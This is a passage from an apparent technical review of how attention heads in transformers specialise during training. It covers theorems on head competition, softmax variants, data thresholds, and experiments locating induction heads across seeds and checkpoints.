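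$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\mu_i^{*}}{\mu_i^{h}} \approx \lambda_i d_i\,(\omega_i^{*} - \omega_i^{h}), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\omega_i^{*}}{\omega_i^{h}} \approx \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{d_e}}\,(\mu_i^{*} - \mu_i^{h})$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the task and $d_e$ the length of the key vectors. The reading strengths are equal at first, so the first rate is zero. The second is positive, because the leader writes more strongly, and its reading strength therefore pulls ahead. That makes the first rate positive too, and the lead in writing grows in turn. The heads also interfere with each other, since their outputs add up, but at this stage the interference is nearly the same for every head and cancels out of the comparison.

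The equations resemble those of the toy model with four factors. Each of the two strengths is a product of two learned factors, and each strength grows faster when the other is large. If the strengths are balanced, their product grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own 1.5th power.

The loss on a task stays almost flat until a threshold time and then drops quickly. The threshold time is inversely proportional to the initial reading strength, so halving that strength doubles the wait. In a simulation with three heads, three tasks and 100 examples per prompt, each head started out ahead of the others on a different task and ended up handling that task.

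The theorem describes precisely how a head with a lead on a task comes to take over that task, but it assumes that the lead exists and that it lines up with the task boundaries. It does not show how heads with arbitrary random weights would come to split along those boundaries. Heads also don't always divide work by task. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), a single softmax layer also learned linear rules from examples, but its heads separated into a positive and a negative group according to the sign of their combined query-key weights.

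### Heads that first agree and then split

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, let the heads find the relevant directions from random starting weights. In their single-location task, each sequence consists of $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the layer has to output that token. The signal is a mixture of $F$ hidden directions:

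$$\hat{k} = \sum_{f=1}^{F} \theta_f\, k_f^{*}$$

The directions $k_f^{*}$ are the same in every sequence, while the position of the token and the amounts $\theta_f$ can vary.

Each head has one learned vector $k_h$. Its attention score for a token is the dot product of the two, and after softmax the head averages the tokens with the resulting weights. The layer then takes the plain average over its heads. When $D$ is large, the expected squared error depends only on where the heads attend:

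$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big(\delta_{j\epsilon} - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{hj}\Big)^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the position of the relevant token, $\delta_{j\epsilon}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, and $a_{hj}$ is head $h$'s attention weight on position $j$. The error is zero if every head puts all its weight on the relevant token.

Sagitova and colleagues follow training by tracking the overlap of each head with each hidden direction, $m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k_f^{*}$, and a few numbers that describe the rest of the heads' vectors. For large $D$, these quantities satisfy a closed set of equations, so the researchers can compute the course of training without simulating all $D$ coordinates. Simulations with $D = 10{,}000$ agreed closely with the equations.

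In the simplest version, the signal has two parts. One points in the same direction in every sequence, and the other lies along a second direction, but its sign varies randomly between sequences. Every head can use the constant part, but a head that leans toward the positive side of the second direction does better on half the sequences and worse on the rest.

An invented example, which ignores random variation in the scores, shows why two heads gain by leaning opposite ways. There are ten tokens, and the constant direction already gives the relevant one a score 1 higher than the other nine. If a head leans toward one side, this lead rises to 2 when the sign matches and falls to 0 when it does not.

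| Arrangement | Average weight on the relevant token, positive sign | Same, negative sign | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head leans | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Both lean toward positive | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| One leans each way | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The split helps because softmax is nonlinear. Raising the relevant token's lead in score from 1 to 2 adds 0.22 to a head's weight on that token, while lowering the lead from 1 to 0 removes only 0.13.

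Sagitova and colleagues proved that training has two phases. In the first, which takes a number of samples proportional to $D$, all heads move together toward the average signal, here the constant direction. They remain nearly alike, and their overlaps with the flipping direction stay close to zero. In the second, the heads separate after a number of samples proportional to $D \log D$.

The logarithm comes from the size of the initial differences. A random vector has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ with any particular direction. Near the unspecialised state, the overlap grows exponentially:

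$$m(\tau) \approx m(0)\,e^{c\tau}$$

It takes a time of about $\tfrac{1}{c}\log\sqrt{D}$ to reach a size that no longer depends on $D$, and each unit of time uses on the order of $D$ samples. In a simulation with two heads and $D = 10{,}000$, the heads began to learn the constant direction at time 1 and the flipping direction at about time 10. The proof for the second phase assumes that the average signal and the initial weights are small, but simulations beyond that range showed the same sequence.

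The heads first learn the hidden direction whose amount $\theta_f$ varies most, because its growth rate $c$ is highest and it leaves the plateau soonest. The others follow in order of decreasing variation, and directions whose amounts vary equally emerge together. Sagitova and colleagues proved the initial ordering and supported the later stages with heuristic arguments and numerical solutions.

With ordinary softmax, heads divide the labour by learning combinations of signs rather than taking one direction each. If there are two directions, the heads move toward the four combinations (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−), so every head uses both directions. When the relevant tokens were images of handwritten digits, softmax heads also learned vectors that mixed several digits.

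Random starting weights sometimes split the eight heads unevenly between the two sides at first. Misplaced heads later crossed over until the sides were even. An early lead is therefore less decisive here than in the theorem of Chen, Sheen and colleagues, which guarantees that the head that first leads on a task keeps it.

### What surplus heads do

A layer may have more heads than the task needs. In the single-location model, the extra heads do harm under ordinary softmax because each head's attention weights always sum to one. A head that does not detect the relevant token still returns an average of irrelevant ones, which adds noise to the layer's output.

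Giving each head a fixed learned weight does not solve the problem, because a head that matches a signal $\theta$ is a poor match for $-\theta$ and so may be essential for one sequence and useless for the next. Sagitova and colleagues proved that if both signals occur often enough, neither ordinary softmax nor softmax with a fixed weight per head can reach zero error, whatever vectors the heads learn.

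They compared two alternatives that let a head's influence depend on the sequence. The first, softmax-1, adds a term $e^{b_h}$ to the denominator:

$$a_{hj} = \frac{v\, e^{s_{hj}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_m e^{s_{hm}}}$$

If all of a head's scores are low, the extra term dominates and the head outputs almost nothing. The learned factor $v$ makes up for the heads that are switched off. With the second alternative, Bayes-softmax, all heads share one denominator:

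$$a_{hj} = \frac{e^{s_{hj} + b_h}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\sum_m e^{s_{h'm} + b_{h'}}}$$

A head with a high score anywhere in the sequence then reduces the weights of all the other heads. Bayes-softmax has the same form as the best possible estimator for this task. When the signal can take only a limited number of values, Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest achievable error with one head per value.

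Suppose a layer has four heads and ten tokens. One head gives the relevant token a score of 8 and every other token a score of 0, while the other three heads give every token a score of 0. The calculation uses $b_h = 6$ and $v = 4$ for softmax-1, and $b_h = 0$ for Bayes-softmax.

| Attention function | Layer's weight on the relevant token | Weight on each irrelevant token |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.32 | 0.075 |
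| Softmax-1 | 0.89 | 0.008 |
| Bayes-softmax | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The attention function also affects how much heads specialise. Bayes-softmax heads tended to learn single directions instead of combinations, and on the handwritten digits they learned vectors with distinct digit shapes.

In trained layers with eight heads, Sagitova and colleagues removed one head after another and rescaled the output of the rest. They could remove all but about one head per hidden direction without much loss. When they removed more, layers with softmax-1 or Bayes-softmax got worse by more than layers with ordinary softmax did, which suggests that the softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax layers relied more on each remaining head.

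How much harm surplus heads do depends on the model. In the regression setting of Chen, Sheen and colleagues, training drives the writing strength of a non-leading head toward zero, so the head does no harm. Transformers can also learn to write less, and a head can put its weight on an attention sink when there is nothing useful to copy. The theory therefore explains why a useless head might persist, but it does not show that surplus heads make language models worse.

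### How much data specialisation needs

During ordinary training, a model sees more text as it takes more steps, so heads may specialise late either because gradient descent is slow to leave a plateau or because the data seen so far do not favour specialised heads. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separate the two explanations by fixing the dataset and asking which weights minimise the training loss.

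They use the single-location task with $N$ training sequences and add a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. The important quantity is $\alpha = N/D$, the number of sequences per dimension. In the version with a constant and a flipping direction, two heads can be in one of three phases:

| Phase | Do the heads differ? | What have they learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | No | The constant direction |
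| Different but unspecialised | Yes | The constant direction, plus accidents of the training data |
| Specialised | Yes | The constant direction, and opposite sides of the flipping one |

When the penalty is strong enough, the best solution is symmetric below a critical value of $\alpha$ and specialised above it. The overlaps with the flipping direction are zero up to that value and then grow continuously. In the limit of infinite $D$, the test error has a kink at the same point, so this is a phase transition in the physicists' sense. Training runs with $D = 2{,}000$ followed the predicted curves.

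With a weak penalty, the middle phase appears between the other two. The heads' vectors clearly differ, but in directions unrelated to the signal. These differences help fit the particular training sequences but don't help recover the flipping direction. An experimenter who compared the heads' attention patterns in this phase would find two distinct heads, although neither had learned anything the other had not.

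When several directions vary with different strengths, the heads recover them in a series of transitions as the dataset grows, from strongest to weakest. The heads also recover them in this order over training time, but here the order follows from the best solution for each dataset, regardless of how training finds it.

In one limit, Catteau and colleagues derive an exact link between data and time. Let $C$ be the steepest downward curvature of the expected loss at the point where no head has learned any direction. During training, the first overlap grows as $e^{C\tau}$. On a fixed dataset, the data favour specialisation with a strength of $\alpha C$ and the penalty opposes it with a strength of $\lambda$, so specialised heads win once $\alpha C > \lambda$. This gives

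$$\frac{\tau^{\text{spec}}}{\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)} = \frac{\alpha^{\text{spec}}}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{C}$$

where $\eta$ is the scale of the initial weights. The equation holds for a strong penalty, a correspondingly large dataset and very small initial weights. Outside that limit, Catteau and colleagues expect the values to differ but the mechanism to remain.

They also looked for the effect in BERT-Small, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Their version had four layers of eight heads each. They trained it from random weights on separate datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long, with five random seeds per dataset size. The same words stayed masked in each sequence throughout training, so that repeated passes did not create new data. For every run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text.

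They then measured how well attention followed grammar in 1,000 newspaper sentences. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root has a parent. For example, a subject's parent is its verb. For each word, they found the word that a head's attention linked to it most strongly and checked whether that was its parent. They reported the share of correct parents for the best single head.

This score rose sharply within a limited range of dataset sizes, where the loss also changed abruptly. The model overfitted small datasets before any head acquired the pattern, but with large datasets the pattern appeared suddenly during training and then stayed. The result supports the idea that the amount of data limits when such heads can form.

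The experiment is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. A score for the best head shows that one head follows grammar, but not that the others do something different. The four most frequent grammatical relations also emerged at about the same dataset size, whereas the model predicts that signals of different strength emerge one after another. Catteau and colleagues did find this pattern when they trained a transformer on artificial sequences in which three groups of earlier positions mattered to different degrees. The transformer used more of the groups as its dataset grew.

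### How these models differ from transformers

The single-location model holds fixed several things that a transformer learns. Its value matrix is the identity, so each head copies tokens unchanged and cannot reduce what it writes. This also rules out the feedback loop between scores and values. The query is the same for every sequence, so a head always attends to the same kind of token. An induction head could not form here, because its query has to depend on the current token. The layer also has no output projection or residual stream, and no other layer feeds into it.

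Chen, Sheen and colleagues train all four matrices and let the query depend on the prompt, which brings their model closer to a real attention layer, but they assume initial weights that already fit the tasks. Both models have only one layer, so neither can show how a head in one layer comes to depend on a head in another, as induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

Catteau and colleagues also assume replica symmetry in their calculations. Their method considers many copies of the model fitted to the same data, and replica symmetry means that every pair of copies is equally similar. This assumption can fail when the loss has many separate minima, and it has not been proved for their case. Their simulations agree with the predictions where they checked, but they warn that the assumption needs particular scrutiny when the penalty is weak, which is when the unspecialised heads with different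 vectors appear.

The theory of how heads separate during training also assumes some form of plain gradient descent, but the choice of optimiser can change how heads divide the work. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed Muon, an optimiser used for DeepSeek-V4 and other recent models. Muon gives each update to a weight matrix about the same strength in every direction it affects. In linear attention, all heads are learned at the same time under a simplified version of Muon, but one by one under gradient flow. The toy with four factors illustrates this difference. If every factor grows at the same constant rate, the heads that started at 0.02 and 0.01 end at about 0.57 and 0.43 instead of 0.94 and 0.06.

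Dragutinović and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a small softmax transformer with two layers of two heads each. It learned to step around a circle of eight numbers, with a different step size in each sequence. After training with stochastic gradient descent, one head contributed more than the other, and the model could also take backward steps of two, which were absent from its training data. After training with Muon, the heads contributed more equally, and the model did poorly on those steps. The researchers did not test whether the same difference appears in large language models.

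## Which head ends up with the skill?

In the simplified attention layer studied by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, the initial weights alone determine which head learns a task. The head that starts with the largest writing strength on the task ends up learning it. A full transformer has several interdependent layers and trains on random batches of text. To find out what determines the outcome there, researchers have trained small transformers many times, varying the initial weights, the data or the set of active heads.

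### Training one head at a time

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained transformers with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to supply that character's label, so for the sequence A 0 B 1 A the answer was 0. The labels came from a set of five and changed at random between sequences, so the model could not memorise which label went with which character. It had to find the earlier copy of the character and repeat the label that followed, as an induction head does.

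The loss first levelled off with accuracy at about 50%. This was above the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels, because the model had learned that the answer is always one of the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. During the drop, all eight heads in the second layer came to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one. Head 3 did so first and ended up doing so most strongly.

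To see whether Head 3 had some special ability, Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same initial weights with only one of its eight second-layer heads active throughout, and repeated this for each head. Every head learned the task alone and reached near-perfect accuracy on the training data, though more slowly than the eight heads together. The sudden drop came at a different time for each head, and earliest for Head 3.

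Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may all improve in parallel, and that the one that improves fastest removes most of the error the others would have learned from.

This explanation accounts for which head formed first better than it accounts for the order of the others. Head 1 was the second to form and the second strongest in the full model, but when trained alone it was the third slowest of the eight to learn. The match for first place is also limited evidence, since two unrelated rankings of eight heads would put the same head first one time in eight. Singh and colleagues also trained Head 3 together with each of the other heads in turn. The pairs' loss curves were much closer to the full model's, but the order in which the pairs learned still did not match the order in which the heads had formed.

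One possible reason is that the second-layer heads share a first layer. In the full model, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and at least three of the induction heads used the output of the same one. Once such a head forms, slower induction heads can use it too. That could help Head 1 form early alongside Head 3, although these runs do not isolate the effect.

Another possibility is that later heads learn whatever the first one gets wrong. Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. With only Head 3 active, the trained model failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. Head 5 alone was right on 56% of those sequences, compared with 65% overall, so they seem to be harder in general rather than sequences Head 5 specializes in. But when they gave each head perfect attention and tested only its copying, Head 3 made more errors on two of the five labels, and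 Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those labels.

### Clamping and the three subcircuits

How fast a head learns depends on what it has to learn. To study the parts of a circuit separately, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the model learns. Clamping shows how the rest of the circuit learns when one part already works, while removing a head from a finished model shows what the model depends on at that point.

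They kept only Head 3 active in the second layer and supplied different parts of the induction circuit in finished form.

| Supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Attention to the previous token in one first-layer head | Much the same |
| The complete first-layer step | Plateau, then a drop that took less than half as long |
| Correct attention in Head 3 | Smoothly, with no plateau |
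| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The first-layer step and the copying | Almost smoothly |

From these results they identified three subcircuits that each learn smoothly when the other two already work:

1. In the first layer, a head attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
2. In the second layer, the induction head's query matches the right key.
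3. The induction head copies the label it finds to the output.

Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy to learn.

A small calculation shows why three unfinished parts take so long together. Singh and colleagues used a product of three vectors, but single numbers are enough. Let the model's output be $abc$, with a target of 1, and train it by gradient flow on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, then $a$ grows at the rate $1 - a$ and the error shrinks from the first moment. If all three start at the same small value, they stay equal and each follows

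$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - a^3)\,a^2$$

At $a = 0.01$ this rate is only 0.0001. The table gives the time until the output reaches half its target when every unfinished number starts at 0.01.

| Numbers still to learn | Time to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |

With three unfinished numbers, the wait is roughly one divided by the starting value. If one head starts at 0.01 and a second starts at 0.011, the second reaches half the target at time 90, when the first, training separately, has reached only about 0.1% of it. In this toy model, a 10% advantage is therefore enough to decide which head ends up with the skill. Real heads share some of their parts, which would narrow the gap.

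The training data also affect how quickly each part develops. Adding more characters slowed only the matching, and adding more labels slowed only the copying. A head whose initial weights favour copying might therefore lead on data with many labels and fall behind on data with many characters. Singh and colleagues did not test this.

Researchers have found that a head's progress depends on how well its initial weights fit the layer below. In one experiment, they trained a new second layer on top of each of three first layers taken from finished models, all with working previous-token heads. The second layer learned much faster on the first layer from a model that had started with the same random weights as the new one. A previous-token head can write information into the residual stream in many directions, and the directions it uses seem to depend on its initial weights. An induction head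 therefore has an advantage if its query and key matrices already read from the right directions.

### Competing circuits in a three-layer model

A model with more layers has more places to build the same circuit. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. Each training sequence contains four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and the model has to supply that pair's second token. An induction circuit can use the heads in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The earlier head attends to the previous token, and the later one finds the match.

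Musat and colleagues first proved that, for a broad class of such tasks, weights that start as a combination of interpretable directions, such as "attend to the previous position", remain a combination of those directions under gradient descent on the average loss. The proof assumes a simplified attention-only model with fixed value and output matrices.

For the three-layer model, the researchers kept only the seven directions that the three circuits need, and they removed any other component after every training step. They set five of the seven to zero at the start and varied the other two:

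- $\beta$ is the strength with which the layer-2 head matches its token against what the layer-1 head copied.
- $\beta''$ is the strength with which the layer-3 head matches its token against what the layer-2 head copied.

The researchers drew several thousand pairs of starting values between 0 and 0.6 and trained a model from each. To identify the winning circuit, they kept only one circuit at a time and checked which gave the lowest loss.

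| Circuit | Starting strength it contains | When it tended to win |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | $\beta''$ | $\beta''$ started large |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Neither | $\beta$ started large |
| Layers 1 and 2 | $\beta$ | Both started large |

The initial values divided the models into clear regions, but the circuit that started strongest did not always end up with the skill. A large $\beta$ helped the circuit in layers 1 and 3 form, although that circuit does not use $\beta$. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 formed only when $\beta''$ was large, although it does not use $\beta''$ either.

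Musat and colleagues explain this by how the circuits affect each other's growth. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 both need the layer-1 head to attend to the previous token, so progress on one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the later heads for different jobs, so it conflicts with both. A large $\beta''$ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and lets the one in layers 1 and 2 grow. Consistent with this explanation, the boundaries were sharp between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and each of the others, but not between the two circuits that share the layer-1 head.

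Predicting the outcome from the initial weights is therefore hard even with only three possible circuits and two varying numbers. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, any of which could in principle form an induction circuit. All of its weights also start at random values, whereas most of the relevant strengths here started at zero.

### Six seeds, six sets of heads

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports on six models with the same 51-million-parameter architecture, each trained from a different random seed. Each model has eight layers of 16 heads. The training data mixed simple children's stories with examples that mention a secret code and later prompt for it. All six models learned to retrieve the code.

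To find the heads involved, the study measured how much each head's output at the question varied across 2,000 examples. If a head reads the code, its output changes with the code, whereas a head that always reads the same default position produces almost the same output. The study calculated the effective number of directions in these outputs as $e^{\mathcal{H}}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of their squared singular values, scaled to sum to one. In the model with seed 42, this number rose from about 2 to above 20 for four heads as the model learned the task.

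The same measure picked out different heads in every model.

| Seed | Heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| 314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

The same heads recur across models about as often as chance would predict. The 15 pairs of models share five heads in total, and picking the same number of heads at random from each model, within the same layers, would also give about five. The most repeated include L7H13, which appears in three models. The layers are more consistent than the head numbers, since five of the six models used only the last three layers.

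The study then tested whether the heads that matter in one model also matter in another. A summary chart of all six models shows a large effect only when a model loses its own heads. The detailed results for seeds 42 and 271 are less clear-cut. The table gives the share of codes retrieved at training step 4,000 for seed 42 and step 2,000 for seed 271.

| Heads removed | Model with seed 42 | Model with seed 271 |
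|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Seed 42's heads, in layer 0 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Seed 271's heads, in layers 6 and 7 | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

Seed 42's model did not need the heads that seed 271's model used. It still retrieved 82.6% of the codes after losing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7. But removing seed 42's four heads from seed 271's model did as much damage as removing seed 271's own heads.

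*Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes that both models use the same four heads in layer 0 and that seed 271's model also uses later heads. Head numbers are arbitrary, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16, so the two models would be very unlikely to match by chance. A simpler explanation is that seed 271's model depends on layer 0 more generally, so that removing almost any four heads there would hurt retrieval. Testing this would require removing random layer-0 heads from that model, but its random control removed heads only from layers 6 and 7. In seed 42's model, removing four other layer-0 heads made no difference to retrieval.

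The location of the skill may also affect how well it generalises. On harder examples, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, seed 271's model reached 66% and seed 42's reached 33%. Two models are too few to show that the heads caused the difference.

### The same starting body, trained three times

A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so comparing seeds does not show which of the two matters. Fittschen and colleagues partly separated them by starting three runs from the same randomly initialised transformer body (all the attention heads and MLPs in its 12 layers). The runs differed in their initial embeddings, the order of the English training text and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

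They repeated this with donors, their term for bodies that had already trained on something else. One donor had trained on ordinary English, another only on sequences of part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb", and a third on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matching brackets. The English and part-of-speech donors had formed induction circuits, but the Shuffle-Dyck donor had not. Every run began with new embeddings and a new output layer.

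The researchers compared the sets of induction heads at the end of the three runs, two runs at a time, using the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. They also correlated the pattern scores of all 144 heads between runs.

| Starting body | Induction heads found in all three runs | Found in at least one run | Jaccard overlap | Correlation |
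|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Shuffle-Dyck donor | 0 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Part-of-speech donor | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| English donor | 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The three runs from the random body formed 12 induction heads, all in different places. The lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself, because two random sets of four heads out of 144 would rarely share one. The correlation of 0.01 is more informative because it covers every head, so it also rules out the possibility that the same heads narrowly missed the threshold each time.

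Fittschen and colleagues conclude that neither the architecture nor the initialisation determines where induction heads form. Their evidence supports this only for the body's initial weights, because the embeddings, which are also part of the initialisation, changed. The body may also have slightly influenced previous-token heads, whose scores correlated at 0.21 between runs.

By contrast, when the donor already had an induction circuit, the heads that all three runs shared were exactly the ones the donor had formed, even though the new tokens were unrelated to the old ones. The circuit can be reused because it matches a token with an earlier copy of itself, whatever the token means. Earlier training alone did not fix the location, since the runs from the Shuffle-Dyck donor formed induction heads in 19 different places.

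The researchers also wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random body, using measurements of the English donor but copying none of its weights. Before training, the circuit's four induction heads had pattern scores between 0.74 and 0.81. After training on 30 million words, the induction heads were still in their chosen places, and the model predicted text as well as models that started from the full donor. A working circuit can therefore determine where the skill ends up without any other knowledge from the donor.

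In video models too, specialized heads can appear in the same layer across training runs but under different head numbers. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, tracked nine training runs and examined the heads that connect video frames. Heads with sharply focused attention appeared in the first block of every run, but their head numbers within that block matched between runs no better than chance. One head attended mostly to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in another. Removing ten such heads had no detectable effect on the researchers' measure of video quality, so these findings describe only attention patterns.

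### Does the initialisation pick the winner?

Two training runs with the same initial weights, data, data order and arithmetic give the same result. The theorem and the experiments do not show which of these factors matters most, and each study changed a different combination of them.

| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | All initial weights | Data order | Little or no difference in their findings |
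| Musat and colleagues | Architecture and task | Two initial strengths, as well as the data drawn | Clear regions for each circuit |
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | Architecture and task | Random seed | Different heads each time |
| Fittschen and colleagues, random body | Initial body | Embeddings, data order, tokenizer | No shared induction heads |
| Fittschen and colleagues, English donor | Trained body | Embeddings, data order, tokenizer | Mostly the same heads |

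The embeddings could explain much of the apparent conflict, because a head's first attention scores depend on them as well as on its own matrices. In the theorem, the inputs always follow the same distribution, so a head's lead on a task is well defined. Fittschen and colleagues drew new embeddings for every run, so a different head may have had the lead each time even though the heads' own weights were the same. Singh and colleagues changed only the order of the data, so the embeddings started from the same values in each run. Their result suggests that the same heads kept their lead, but it is a summary of their findings and doesn't include the ranking of heads in each run.

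Sampling noise, which the theorem of Chen, Sheen and colleagues leaves out, could also overturn a narrow lead. Narrow leads are more likely with more heads. Suppose each head's initial advantage is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among eight heads, the best averages about 1.4 and the second best 0.9. Among 144, the averages are about 2.6 and 2.3, so the leader is ahead by a much smaller fraction. A donor's induction circuit gives its heads a far larger lead than chance would, which could explain why they kept the skill through changes of embeddings, data and tokenizer.

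The theorem covers a single layer, but the three-layer experiment shows that strengthening part of one circuit can help another circuit win. In a model with several layers, the initial weights may still decide the outcome, but no single head's starting strength would be enough to predict it.

The optimiser seems less likely to explain the difference between the studies, because Fittschen and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser that Singh and colleagues used. The time of measurement could matter more, because Fittschen and colleagues compared the heads at the end of training, when a skill might already have moved from the head that first acquired it. A more direct test would train a 12-layer model several times from the same initial body and embeddings, change only the order of the text, and record which heads form the induction circuit first.

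## When does a skill appear in a head, and does it stay there?

Induction heads form during a short period early in training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one gained from context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this gain appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the gain then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change.

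They also ran more than 50,000 head ablations. For small models without MLPs, they judged that there was strong causal evidence that induction heads supply most of the gain from context. For large models, they had only correlations. Later work has explained much of the timing and found that the heads that carry a skill often change after the model has learned it.

### What determines the timing

The window depends on how the model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes $B$ (sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence). They dated emergence to the point where the best head's pattern score begins to climb. The number of updates before that point closely followed

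$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Multiplying the number of updates by $BC$ gives the number of tokens, $e^{13.26} B^{0.63} C^{0.38}$. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch reduces updates by 23% but increases tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as much text. The formula omits model size because it made no significant difference, and the relation held from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

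Induction heads therefore appear after fewer updates when contexts are longer. Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite in their simplified task, where longer sequences led to longer plateaus. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer text makes the relevant position harder to find but also supplies more tokens per update and, in natural language, more repeated pairs.

Induction heads do not form unless the training text contains enough repeated pairs of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues tested how much repetition they need by varying two properties of the text. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, which was followed by some token B. Reliability is how often B follows A again. At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed if reliability was 30% or more, but not if it was 10% or 20%. At a reliability of 10%, they never formed, however high the frequency.

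Repetition was not sufficient either. In artificial text where each token was drawn independently of the one before, no head acquired the induction pattern, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, although other measures showed partial copying.

### Ablation before, during and after a transition

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) removed heads from a small transformer at three stages as it learned a single task. The transformer had four layers with four heads each. Each input contained a six-character string with $K$ possible answers and a two-character selector that determined which answer was right.

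The model quickly learned which answers went with each string, but at first it did not use the selector. Its loss stayed at $\log K$, the loss from guessing evenly among the $K$ candidates, before dropping to nearly zero. This delay was about 1,600 steps with 10,000 training examples and 3,950 with 20,000, regardless of $K$.

The model began to use the selector well before the loss dropped. Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among examples and recorded when this started to raise the loss. On average, that happened about halfway through the period before the drop.

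Sahasrabudhe then zeroed each of the 16 heads in turn. The table shows how much zeroing each of the four heads in the first layer raised the loss, in nats.

| Stage | L0H3, $K=10$ | Other three heads, $K=10$ | L0H3, $K=20$ | Other three heads, $K=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 0.019 | 0.012 or less | 0.022 | 0.015 or less |
| During the drop | 1.41 | 1.27 to 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.03 to 1.07 |
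| After the drop | 3.65 | 3.13 to 3.37 | 3.69 | 3.28 to 3.61 |

Before the drop, ablation reveals no head that carries the skill. During the drop, L0H3 stands out when there are 20 possible answers, and Sahasrabudhe identifies it as the head that routes the selector. With 10 possible answers, its lead over the next head is only 0.11 nats.

After the drop, removing any first-layer head ruins the predictions. The loss rises by more than $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten answers and 3.00 for twenty, so the damaged model does worse than one that ignores the selector. Each removal must therefore damage more than the model's use of the selector, and ablation no longer singles out one head. These ablations come from single training runs, so the pattern may vary with the seed.

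### The skill stays while the heads change

In larger models too, the answer depends on when the experimenter looks. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models at up to ten checkpoints each (copies of the weights saved during training). Two of them, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. The third, OLMoE, has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts.

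At every checkpoint, Xu measured how much attention each head put on the induction target in random text. Xu counted a head as an induction head if this was at least 50 times what an even spread of attention would give.

| Model | Induction heads at the end | About two-thirds of them detectable by | Share of training | Jaccard overlap between first and final sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens | 2.0% | 0.33 |
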